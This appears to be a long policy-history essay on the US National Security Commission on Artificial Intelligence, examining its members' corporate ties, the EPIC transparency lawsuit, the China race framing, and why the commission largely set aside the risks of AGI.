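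Amodei had also called in September for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing development. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Even if the executives want that protection, their request is fairly good evidence for Piper's view of the incentives, because executives who could comfortably slow down alone would have less reason to ask for a collective arrangement.

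Opponents of AI regulation also now routinely cite competition with China. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". A trade association leader, a lobbyist and a series of advertisements cited China in support of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The argument doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. People who make this argument treat safety rules as a handicap in the race, whereas the commissioners at least presented testing as part of winning.

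It is hard to say how much of this came from the commission. Officials feared China before 2019, and the companies had commercial reasons to race each other. Congress never provided most of the research money that the commissioners wanted, so their advice can't have sped up the technology much through research funding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits the report with a lasting influence on policy, citing the export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022. If those controls slowed China, they may have given the United States more time for safety, but they did nothing to widen the gaps between the American companies racing one another.

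## What did the technology-company members stand to gain, and did it shape the report?

Several companies competing with one another in AI had people on the commission, which advised the country to race. Five of the fifteen commissioners were current or former leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. Critics have argued that the commission's advice served such companies. Their case is good for much of the advice about spending, but much weaker on AGI.

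### Who had a seat

The table groups the commissioners by background, using the posts that EPIC listed for them in December 2019.

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google), Andrew Moore (head of Google Cloud AI), Eric Horvitz (director of Microsoft Research Labs), Andy Jassy (chief executive of Amazon Web Services), Safra Catz (chief executive of Oracle) |
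| Investment | Chris Darby (chief executive of In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies), Gilman Louie (partner in the venture capital firm Alsop Louie Partners) |
| Research and universities | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International) |
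| Former officials | Robert Work and Katharina McFarland (Defense Department), Jason Matheny (intelligence, then CSET), Mignon Clyburn (Federal Communications Commission) |

The groups overlap. McFarland, for example, had become a consultant at Cypress International, and Matheny ran a think tank.

None of these posts was at a civil-liberties group, an arms-control organisation or a laboratory devoted to AI safety. Clyburn's fellowship at the Open Society Foundations, which fund human-rights work, was the closest to a civil-liberties post. Matheny had earlier done work related to AI safety, researching existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer.

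In its preface, NSCAI called its members a diverse group of technologists, executives, academic leaders and national security professionals. The description is accurate, but it shows a narrow range, since most people in those four groups have professional reasons to want more AI. The commissioners said they had consulted ethicists and civil society groups widely before making recommendations, but only a commissioner could refuse to sign the report.

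### The companies' contracts

Most large AI systems run in the cloud, on computing power and storage rented from a provider's data centres. A government that adopts AI quickly will therefore buy a lot of cloud services, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were all competing to sell them.

The largest contest of the period was over JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Microsoft won it in October 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court, and Oracle had already sued over the rules of the competition. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, and in December 2022 it gave all four companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) places on JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion in total. The CIA had also chosen the four, along with IBM, in November 2020 to compete for its own cloud work.

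These contracts don't show that the commissioners steered business to their employers. The Pentagon had planned JEDI before the commission first met, and the companies were competing for it. Catz and Jassy had opposite interests in who won, but both stood to gain from a bigger market. If company money influenced the report, the influence would probably appear in general advice to buy more AI rather than in favours to a particular supplier.

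### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's position was different because he had a large portfolio of his own. In a December 2022 letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI, and that the commission's recommendations could direct public money to those companies. Her account of his interests drew mainly on reports that CNBC and the technology site Protocol had published that October.

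The letter names three companies:

- Rebellion Defense, a military software company backed by Schmidt's venture firm, Innovation Endeavors. The Air Force selected it to compete for up to $950 million in contracts for a battle management system.
- Duality Technologies, also backed by Innovation Endeavors. It won contracts with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt chaired the commission.
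- Beacon, a freight company that uses AI in its supply-chain products. Schmidt invested in it personally.

The $950 million is a ceiling and is little indication of how much Rebellion Defense earned. Warren presented no evidence that Schmidt intervened in any award. Her strongest point is that some of the investments and contracts came while Schmidt was advising the government to spend more on the same technology.

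Eric Schmidt's venture funds, and others in which he had a stake, had invested in at least 57 AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* concludes that Schmidt and his associates played a major role in shaping the law that subsidised American chip factories, and that his investments could benefit from it. The commission had recommended such subsidies, but so had many people who had no stake in them.

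Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* reported that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019. Quartz identified it as a feeder fund for Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with Chinese AI companies in its portfolio. The critics present this as hypocrisy, but the investment gave Schmidt a reason to go easy on China, because someone who owned a share of Chinese AI companies would lose money if Washington succeeded in holding them back. He didn't go easy on China, which counts slightly against the view that he wrote policy to suit his investments.

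### What the rules required

Members of federal advisory committees are usually "special government employees". As Warren explained, they must disclose their finances to the government and sign a statement promising to stay out of "particular matters" that affect their interests. Breaking the conflict-of-interest law can lead to up to five years in prison, or a civil penalty of up to $110,107 for each infraction.

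These rules are poorly suited to a commission like this one. In federal ethics law, a "particular matter" is typically a contract, a grant, a lawsuit or a rule aimed at a narrow group. A recommendation to multiply national spending on AI is probably too general to count. Schmidt could have obeyed the rules and still signed advice that made many of his investments more valuable.

The disclosures were also confidential, so readers of the final report could not check Schmidt's interests as ethics officials could. He had told the government about his investment in Beacon, but Warren noted that the public only later learned of it in connection with his advisory work. His disclosure form ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues' forms, and the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for the commission's records.

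Warren asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt or any other member had received a waiver, sold investments or recused themselves from a decision. She also wanted advisory committees to publish information about their members' ethics and recusals. Her letter does not establish that anyone broke the law.

### A commission behind closed doors

The public also knew little about the meetings until EPIC went to court. EPIC had asked the Defense Department in February 2019, and the commission itself that September, for the commission's records and access to its meetings. By January 2020, according to EPIC, the full commission had met five times and its working groups dozens of times, and it had received more than 100 briefings. None of the meetings had been open to the public.

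EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing documents, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order the immediate release of records in October 2019, but ruled in December that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission.

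Government lawyers then argued that a body covered by the first law could not also fall under the second. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with one face looking backward and one looking forward, and saw no reason it couldn't both release old records and open future meetings.

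The open-meetings law exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and the lawyers also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-timers. McFadden found that their work was temporary and intermittent. The full commission met every other month, its working groups met monthly, and all the members had day jobs. Catz, Jassy, Moore and Horvitz worked at companies with a direct interest in how much AI the government bought.

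The commission released records to EPIC in fourteen batches between January 2020 and February 2021, including working-group papers and emails involving Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. The two sides settled in July 2021, and EPIC called the case "a great success" in Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

One exchange in the first batch might show corporate influence. It concerned a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which restricts how companies such as Google and Microsoft use people's data. But the commission blacked out the names of the people in the exchange, so readers cannot tell whether a company executive was involved or only staff. EPIC also described the other batches and did not mention any company member asking colleagues to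 leave AGI out.

In the preface to its final report, NSCAI listed transparency as one of two principles that had guided its work. It cited about 15 hours of public deliberation, streamed live, and more than 2,500 pages released in response to over two dozen requests. But the commissioners did not mention that EPIC had sued them, and they attributed the public sessions to the commission's status as "a Federal Advisory Committee", which government lawyers had contested in court.

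McFadden's order to open meetings also came late, after the commissioners had agreed on the principles of the interim report and decided in it to set AGI aside. After the ruling they posted drafts for comment, as the law required, and outsiders could see the paragraph on AGI before the final report was finished. If public comments did prompt the commissioners to add a mention of the danger of AGI on page 36, EPIC's lawsuit may deserve some of the credit, although EPIC's own concerns were privacy and civil rights.

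### Did the race framing serve industry?

The broadest criticism of the companies concerns the idea of a race with China. The AI Now Institute studies the power of large technology companies. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that industry and national security figures used the idea to resist regulation, and that it became the settled position of official bodies. The main example is the commission, whose leaders went on to found the privately funded SCSP.

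Companies argued that breaking them up would help their Chinese rivals, that privacy rules would slow them down, and that the country needed to put public money into large-scale AI. Facebook's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared to make the first argument at a congressional hearing in 2018. His notes, captured by a photographer, included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon and Google published a paper presenting new competition laws as a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar case, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

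This is good evidence that companies found the race useful, but most of it comes from outside the commission. Facebook had no seat, and the lobby group's paper appeared six months after the final report. The AI Now Institute also acknowledged that the argument did not always work. In July 2021 President Biden signed an order that rejected the argument and declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was taking tougher action against its own large technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

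In 2026 an article in Transformer extended the argument to defense contractors and AI developers. It draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author on how companies used fear of China to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. The article describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders" but acknowledges that some people who promoted the race sincerely believed in it.

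Ó hÉigeartaigh has made a stronger claim elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper attributes much of the lobbying to the technology industry and compares this with past cases where groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat. It also warns that the story could come true, because China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying that it already is.

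That criticism applies only partly to the commission. Ó hÉigeartaigh was writing about a race to superintelligence, whereas the commissioners mostly worried about existing AI spreading through armies and economies. According to Transformer, the belief that whoever first built AGI would gain lasting dominance took hold in Washington mainly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The commissioners helped make a race with China the normal way to discuss AI, and other people later made AGI the goal of that race.

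The race framing also had sources outside the companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, finds that it came largely from treating AI as a security matter, because officials and policy commentators saw both military and civilian uses for the technology. The review reports the criticism that the framing promotes commercial interests, but doesn't treat that as the main cause. Members of Congress already feared falling behind China when they created the commission, and they wrote competitiveness into its mandate before any commissioners were appointed. Work and McFarland, both former Pentagon officials, would have cared about a rival's weapons without any influence from Amazon.

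Lawmakers then chose executives for many of the seats. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to hear how to win and the companies had something to sell that would help, so each side reinforced the other.

### Comparing the advice with the interests

If the company members shaped the report for profit, its recommendations should favour their companies more than a neutral panel's would. The table shows what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could expect to gain or lose from the main recommendations.

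| Recommendation | Likely effect on the four companies |
|---|---|
| An "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, with $8 billion a year for AI research | Strong gain, through sales of cloud services and AI |
| $32 billion a year for non-defense research | Some gain from new ideas and trained staff, but also more capable competitors |
| Easier skilled immigration | Gain, since all four recruit worldwide |
| Subsidies for chip factories | Indirect gain, as large buyers of chips |
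| Risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI | Small cost, because the rules would fall on agencies |
| A digital academy and civilian reserve | Mixed, since agencies would rely less on contractors |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | Little direct effect, but some risk to business with China |
| A warning about concentration in the AI industry | Against their interests |

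The top of the table fits the critics' view well. A panel of civil-liberties lawyers might also have supported research and immigration, but it would hardly have told the armed forces to adopt AI throughout their work within four years. The commissioners also proposed only mild limits on AI. EPIC credited them with proposing several useful safeguards for federal agencies and a task force to consider legal restrictions, but objected that they had not asked Congress to enact any substantive limits.

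Some of the advice is harder to explain by profit. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners considered the consolidation of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness because it worsened brain drain and stifled competition. Google and Amazon were among the companies consolidating it. Although the commissioners mostly proposed to help smaller organizations with public money, which is easier for a large company to accept than a break-up, a report written to protect the largest companies would have left the warning out.

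Transformer reports that a trade association representing Amazon and Microsoft, among others, later resisted tighter export controls, and that the chipmaker Nvidia called them "misguided". The commissioners had proposed narrower controls, mainly on chipmaking machines, which none of the four companies produces. The proposal therefore cost the companies little, but it didn't obviously earn them anything.

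The companies also received much less than the commissioners asked for. The Pentagon requested roughly $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, by Transformer's figures, while the commission's target for 2025 was $8 billion for research alone. But Warren quoted Schmidt as saying that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and that a similar team had worked on secret spending.

The report's advice most closely matches the technology companies' interests on buying and adopting AI. Company members may plausibly have pushed the report in that direction, but the match doesn't prove they did, because the former Pentagon officials wanted the same thing and the mandate asked for it. Separating these causes would require a draft or an email showing that a company member changed a recommendation the others were inclined to write differently.

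### Would those interests predict silence on AGI?

The case for a commercial motive is that someone who sells AI to the government doesn't want the customer to read that the technology might escape human control. A warning could frighten buyers, attract regulators and give opponents inside the Pentagon a reason to wait. The commissioners worried that a loss of trust would slow adoption. Schmidt's later views also support this case. He argued in Fortune (2023) that the companies developing AI should set its limits, because no one outside the industry "can understand what's possible".

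In 2021, however, the companies had little to fear from a paragraph on AGI. Congress was not seriously considering any law to regulate it, and the campaigns against safety rules for powerful models came later. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". If the commission had written its report during those campaigns, its silence on the danger would look much more suspicious.

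Money also gave some companies a reason to talk about AGI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official eventually decided that this was a sales pitch. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that stories about AGI justify aggressive investment and help private companies shape the policies that govern them. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's survey of the industry, includes a section on "The AGI Mythology" in the same chapter as one on the arms race.

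Two of the companies represented on the commission had a direct stake in AGI. In 2014, when Schmidt was Google's executive chairman, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was openly trying to build general AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, four months after the commission first met, and the two companies announced that they would work together towards AGI. The January draft did not describe AGI as close or ask for a national programme to build it, which it would have done if Moore and Horvitz had wanted the report to promote their employers' most ambitious projects.

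The commissioners were nearly silent on both the benefits and the dangers of AGI. A company promoting AGI might keep quiet about the dangers, but it would have reason to advertise the benefits. The near-silence fits better with the interests of a company selling cloud services and existing AI. Such a company gains nothing from a debate about a machine that doesn't exist yet, but it also has no strong reason to suppress one.

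The final report is the best evidence that company members did not veto discussion of AGI risk for commercial reasons. The fifteen commissioners signed a January draft that did not mention the danger of AGI. Two months later, with the same employers and investments, they approved the passage on page 36 that acknowledged it. Any company member who considered the subject bad for business could have objected, since the report was a consensus, but either nobody did or the objection failed.

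Officials with less at stake, such as those in the Obama White House, had also set aside the danger of AGI. But they took their forecast from private-sector experts, which suggests a less direct kind of company influence. Many such experts built narrow systems for paying customers, and they could have sincerely dismissed AGI whether or not they owned shares.

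## What did the staff, the think tanks and the commissioners who knew the AGI debate contribute?

Some commissioners, staff and advisers knew the AGI debate, so ignorance explains the commission's near-silence no better than money does. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Another, Eric Horvitz, had convened a study of AI's long-term future in 2009. The staff cited a famous book on superintelligence in the interim report, and one of their advisers had already warned in print that an AI race would push countries to deploy unsafe systems. But the commission mostly used these people and sources for other subjects, such as China, visas, weapons and testing.

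### The staff

The executive director, Yll Bajraktari, came from the Pentagon. SCSP's *Ylli Bajraktari*, a profile from the organisation he now runs, says he joined the Defense Department in 2010 and worked as country director for Afghanistan and later India. He then held several posts under Robert Work, the commission's future vice chair, and served as chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser. Just before joining the commission, he was a fellow at the National Defense University, where he planned and ran its first AI seminar for rising military and civilian leaders, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari*.

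This background helps to explain the race framing. McMaster's staff produced the 2017 National Security Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia at the centre of American policy. Its main author, Nadia Schadlow, became one of the commission's advisers. NSCAI's interim report began its account of the challenge with the AI revolution and "the reemergence of great power competition". People who had worked on the 2017 strategy, like the former Pentagon officials on the commission, did not need industry to prompt them to frame AI as a race.

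All 34 staff listed in the interim report appear again in NSCAI's *Staff List* at the end of the final report, four of them as interns. By then the commission had 44 staff and 23 interns. Fourteen of the 44 were new, but the people who had set AGI aside in 2019 were still there when the January 2021 draft called it decades away, so staff turnover can't account for the change in wording.

Twenty-nine of the 44 worked in research and analysis. Three of them are listed with military ranks: an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. More of the researchers were probably on loan from the government, because Bajraktari thanked federal departments for lending both civilian and military personnel, and the list doesn't mark which civilians were on loan. It also leaves out previous jobs, so it doesn't show how many of the staff came from think tanks.

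At least one of the commission's researchers, Matthew Gentzel, has also worked with OpenAI, a company that was trying to build AGI. He was a director of research and analysis at the commission and has been a policy researcher with OpenAI, according to Longview's profile *Matthew Gentzel*. He is on the commission's final staff list but not the 2019 one. The profile doesn't give the order of the two jobs, so it can't be used to show that he brought OpenAI's ideas about AGI to the commission.

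The commission also had 16 advisers in 2019, all of whom were among its about 60 "outside contributors" in 2021. At least three, Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Elsa Kania, had published with CNAS. Another adviser, Jeffrey Ding, was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Matheny had once worked. Ding specialized in China's AI industry, which is the subject the commissioners cited him on.

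### From working group to report

At their first meeting, the commissioners split into four working groups. Each group was to assess the problems in its area and develop recommendations for the full commission, and the results would form the basis of the interim report, according to NSCAI's *Draft Preliminary Report* (2020). The commissioners also heard briefings together, including some at an early meeting from the White House science office, the National Security Council and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank on long-term military competition.

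NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019) contains summaries of three working-group meetings, which EPIC obtained through its lawsuit. They show that staff wrote a research memo for each group. The commissioners discussed it, and the staff then revised it and marked the points on which the commissioners agreed. After the group on military and intelligence applications met in September 2019, its staff had to turn their memo into part of the interim report with the help of a "writing team". They planned to send the commissioners a draft by 27 September and collect their comments by phone the following week.

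The staff wrote the first version and the commissioners corrected it. This is normal for a panel whose members have other jobs, but it gives the staff a good deal of influence over what gets left out. A commissioner with a week to read a draft will notice a sentence that seems wrong more easily than a missing subject.

Some material can be followed from these meetings into print:

- The group on the workforce asked staff to add examples of job titles to a chart of the AI workers that government needed. The interim report has an appendix with seven types of worker and example jobs for each.
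- The group on research heard that the National Science Foundation had left about $190 million of highly rated proposals unfunded in 2018. A note in the interim report gives the figure as $185 million.
- The group on applications concluded that AI needed "top-down leadership" to overcome cultural and organisational barriers. The same idea, in nearly the same words, is in the introduction to the January 2021 draft.

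The legible parts of the three summaries don't mention AGI or long-term safety. The closest passage is from the applications group, which Oracle's Safra Catz chaired. Katharina McFarland and Steve Chien attended, and Andy Jassy of Amazon joined by video and had a representative there. The group called trustworthy AI "an operational necessity" and proposed that, as a minimum standard for adoption, a system should decide faster than a person and at least as accurately, with adequate assurance that it was reliable and safe. It wanted the government to become more "risk tolerant" about systems that met this standard.

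That test is reasonable for software that identifies tanks in photographs, because an analyst can label the same photographs and someone can compare the scores. It would be much harder to apply to a system that plans a long operation by itself, because the system might take thousands of steps that no person would have thought of, and nobody could say which choice was accurate at each step.

AGI was more likely to come up in the group on research, because one of its tasks was to recommend which areas of research the country should prioritise. Its members at the June 2019 meeting, Andrew Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz, met at the Pentagon for four hours. The legible points of agreement in the summary are that America's lead in research was at risk sooner than people appreciated, that Chinese progress and tight federal budgets were eroding it, and that the commission should publicise what earlier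 federal research had achieved.

NSCAI blacked out the group's other conclusions, including a list of six numbered items, under exemption (b)(5) of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold internal deliberations. The six items could include general AI, but they may just as well concern budgets, since the stated purpose of the meeting was to understand how much the government was spending on AI research and on what. The redactions leave open whether the commissioners discussed AGI in private.

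### Whom the staff consulted

An appendix to the interim report names about 170 organisations that briefed commission staff between March and October 2019. Many are federal agencies, branches of the armed forces, defense contractors or universities. Seven have "Indiana" in their names, probably because the staff were studying a naval research centre in the state as a model for regional technology hubs.

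The list also includes likely critics. Staff met the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Data & Society, and Human Rights Watch, which represented the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The staff were evidently willing to hear from people who disagreed with them about weapons and surveillance.

The appendix names none of the three organisations then best known for work on the dangers of AGI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Staff may still have met people from them, because NSCAI described the list as covering "many" of the staff's meetings, and it usually gives only the name of a university. "University of Oxford" might refer to the Future of Humanity Institute, and "University of California, Berkeley" to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but both entries might equally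 refer to academics in other fields, such as law or engineering.

The list includes OpenAI, which had publicly committed itself to building AGI and making it safe. The staff therefore had at least one conversation in 2019 with people who took both goals seriously, though the appendix doesn't record what they discussed. Safety groups also sent the commission written advice on AGI in September 2020, so the subject had been raised with it before the January draft.

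In a letter at the front of the final report, Bajraktari wrote that nearly everyone the commission consulted agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. He also reported hearing concern that AI, "like any technology", could create new challenges and make existing problems worse. The 170 briefings may have left that impression because most of the people giving them wanted to use AI, sell it, study it or regulate particular uses of it, and nearly all of them saw it as a technology like any other.

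### The footnotes

The interim report's 239 endnotes are a better guide to what the staff read than a list of meetings. The table shows how many of the notes cite or thank each of five think tanks.

| Think tank | Notes | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 10 | China's armed forces and technology; loss of control over military technology |
| CSET | 9 | AI workers and immigration |
| Brookings | 3 | Russian disinformation, supply chains, automation |
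| New America | 1 | A translation of China's 2017 AI plan |
| Belfer Center | 1 | Attacks on AI systems |

Together these account for 24 notes, or about a tenth of the total. The staff relied much more on government documents, news stories, congressional testimony and academic work. If think tanks shaped the report, it was probably more through their people than their papers. Kania is named in seven notes, including those for the translation of the Chinese plan and for studies of quantum computing and biotechnology. The staff also cited Work for a CNAS paper on China's military strategy.

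CSET's contribution is the most surprising. Its founder had worked on existential risk and its main subject was AI and security, yet none of the nine notes that mention CSET is about accidents or alignment. Six are about the supply of AI talent, mostly immigration, and two are about China. In the ninth, the commissioners thank CSET's staff for helpful analysis.

The commissioners did cite some research on AI safety. The technical appendix cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in support of its claim that the science of testing must keep pace with new applications in order to prevent accidents. Horvitz later cited the paper too. Three notes cite Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, which is about the loss of control over military technology. One of them quotes him only on how little senior officials understand about new technology.

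Another three notes cite *Killer Apps*, a 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Scharre, one of the commission's advisers. Scharre argued that belief in an AI race would lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger. Kelsey Piper criticised the final report on much the same grounds two years later. One note reports Scharre's advice to spend more on safety research, and another uses the article as a source on protein folding. The commissioners accepted the advice about funding, at least in principle, but not the argument about a race that made it urgent.

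The staff treated Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on how machines might escape human control, in a similar way. They cited it in the paragraph of the interim report that sets AGI aside, to support the list of things that machines did badly. The cited pages are the start of Bostrom's chapter on the possible paths to superintelligence. The report used only his concession there that machines are far inferior to people in general intelligence, and left out the question he asks next, which is how they might overtake us.

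The notes also help to explain the interim report's remark that AI could be "existentially threatening". Its source is an article by Horowitz on AI and the balance of power, so the remark very probably does not refer to a machine that nobody could control.

Some of the technical sources would have made AGI seem remote. Two notes cite a January 2017 study for the Pentagon by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. The study has AGI in its title, and JASON's members wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". The staff cited only its chapters on deep learning, but they clearly had the whole study. They also cited Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* and a research roadmap from American computer scientists, from which they concluded that there was a "growing consensus" that current methods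 of machine learning had significant limits and that fundamentally new ones would be needed.

This was a respectable view in 2019, and someone who held it would naturally put AGI decades away. But there was another respectable view at OpenAI, which the staff had met. Its researchers were betting that much larger versions of existing systems would bring substantial progress.

The final report's background chapter on AI follows the same pattern. None of its 16 notes in the online edition cites research on AI safety. Two cite work by Moore, one of the commissioners, one cites CSET on private investment, and one cites the GPT-3 paper. The chapter relies on a public debate among AI experts from December 2020 for the direction of AI research in the coming decade. It also borrows Moore's line that the important question about AI is no longer how it works but what it can do for its users.

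The online summaries of the two chapters on danger have even fewer notes. The summary of chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, has eight, which cite the United Nations, the Pentagon and the State Department. The summary of chapter 7, on justified confidence, has six, and the only outside source they cite is an engineering standard. Neither summary cites any of the five think tanks. Because the full chapters are longer, the notes to the summaries are better evidence of what the commission thought most readers needed than of what the staff had read.

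### What Matheny, Horvitz and Ford thought

Matheny is the hardest commissioner to describe as ignorant of the debate. In 2007, his paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* argued in *Risk Analysis* that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could be worth a great deal, because it would protect everyone who might live in the future. Its worked example was an asteroid strike, not AI. He later ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and founded CSET in 2019.

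CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, had the same concerns. The foundation is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focuses partly on global catastrophic risks. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same source.

The notes in the interim report suggest that CSET did not press the commission on AGI, which is evidence against the idea that funders decided what think tanks wrote. CSET was a new organisation that wanted to be useful to officials, who were asking about visas and Chinese technology. It may have gained a hearing in Washington by answering those questions first. That would have been a sensible strategy for people who cared about AGI and expected to need influence later, but the notes would look the same if CSET's researchers just found immigration interesting.

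A commissioner who worried about AGI could also have supported much of the final report without mentioning the subject. Such a person would have reason to favor better testing, more research on how AI systems reach their results, and a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. They would also have reason to favor limits on the sale of chipmaking equipment, since the largest AI systems need the most advanced chips. Matheny's signature therefore doesn't show that he agreed with the forecast in the January draft or thought the danger too small to discuss.

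Horvitz knew the debate just as well and was more sceptical. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. Most doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They still saw value in more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce the chance of unpleasant surprises.

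In 2015 Horvitz told the BBC that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. He had also recently started Stanford's AI100 study and had put loss of control on its list of subjects. He seems to have thought the question was legitimate and the answer probably reassuring.

The 2009 panel's conclusion is very close to the position the commission took a decade later. Both groups of experts set aside the dramatic scenario and recommended work on reliability. Horvitz and Matheny both worked on the Key Considerations, which include warnings about badly chosen objectives, so their knowledge reached the commission's documents as advice to engineers about building dependable systems. Both men could support that advice whatever they thought about AGI.

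Kenneth Ford had a different objection. He ran the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which builds technology to extend what people can do. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Ford argued that making a machine pass for a human was a bad goal for AI. They later compared this goal to early attempts to fly by copying birds, which failed until engineers studied lift instead.

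Ford's argument is about what researchers should try to build, and it doesn't settle whether a general system would be dangerous. A machine could outperform people at most kinds of work, and be dangerous, without thinking as they do. But someone who considers artificial humans a distraction will probably see little reason to devote a chapter to preparing for them.

The interim report's paragraph on AGI would have suited Ford well. It appears under the heading "Narrow AI and Human-Machine Teaming" and ends with machines that support people and work alongside them. There is no evidence that he wrote it, and Horvitz and Moore could have written something similar. The January 2021 draft would have suited him less, because the commissioners used it to urge the country to work towards AI with more human-like abilities.

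If Matheny had wanted a strong warning about AGI in the final report, he would have needed every commissioner to agree. Most of his colleagues were executives, investors or former officials, who would probably have looked to the AI researchers on the panel for a judgment. Horvitz had said publicly that he didn't expect a loss of control, and Ford thought the field should have other goals. A short passage like the one on page 36 would have been much easier for both of them to accept.

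## How did the commission's people and later US bodies treat AGI after 2021?

Four years after the commissioners called AGI decades away, their successors were advising a president on how to reach it before China. They treated AGI as part of the existing race and wrote even less about keeping control of it than the commissioners had in the final report. Schmidt's position was less settled. He came to describe uncontrolled AI as a danger to every country, then complained a few months later that Silicon Valley was thinking too much about superhuman machines.

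### A private successor

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) four days after the commission dissolved in October 2021. Many of the commission's staff moved there, Yll Bajraktari became its chief executive, and Robert Work joined the board. Bajraktari told a Senate forum in late 2023 that Henry Kissinger had urged them to found it (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). Their model was the Special Studies Project, which Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s and which influenced American Cold War strategy. Fortune (2025) described Schmidt as SCSP's chair and major funder, and SCSP as a subsidiary of his family's private foundation.

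SCSP's leaders mostly continued the commission's programme, although they no longer needed fifteen signatures, a mandate from Congress or open meetings. This suggests that those constraints were not the only thing that had kept AGI out of the commission's work. The AI Now Institute quotes the leaders' warning of September 2022 that the country was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the race. In his statement a year later, Bajraktari again asked for $32 billion for AI research, a Technology Competitiveness Council and more skilled immigration. He wanted existing regulators to concentrate on the uses of AI with the largest consequences for society, and perhaps a central authority later. He did not mention AGI, although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year.

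In September 2024 Bajraktari published "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming" in *Foreign Policy*. SCSP published a good deal between those two dates, so they don't show exactly when its leaders changed their minds. They suggest that better AI models influenced them more than freedom from the commission's rules did.

### Laws and chips

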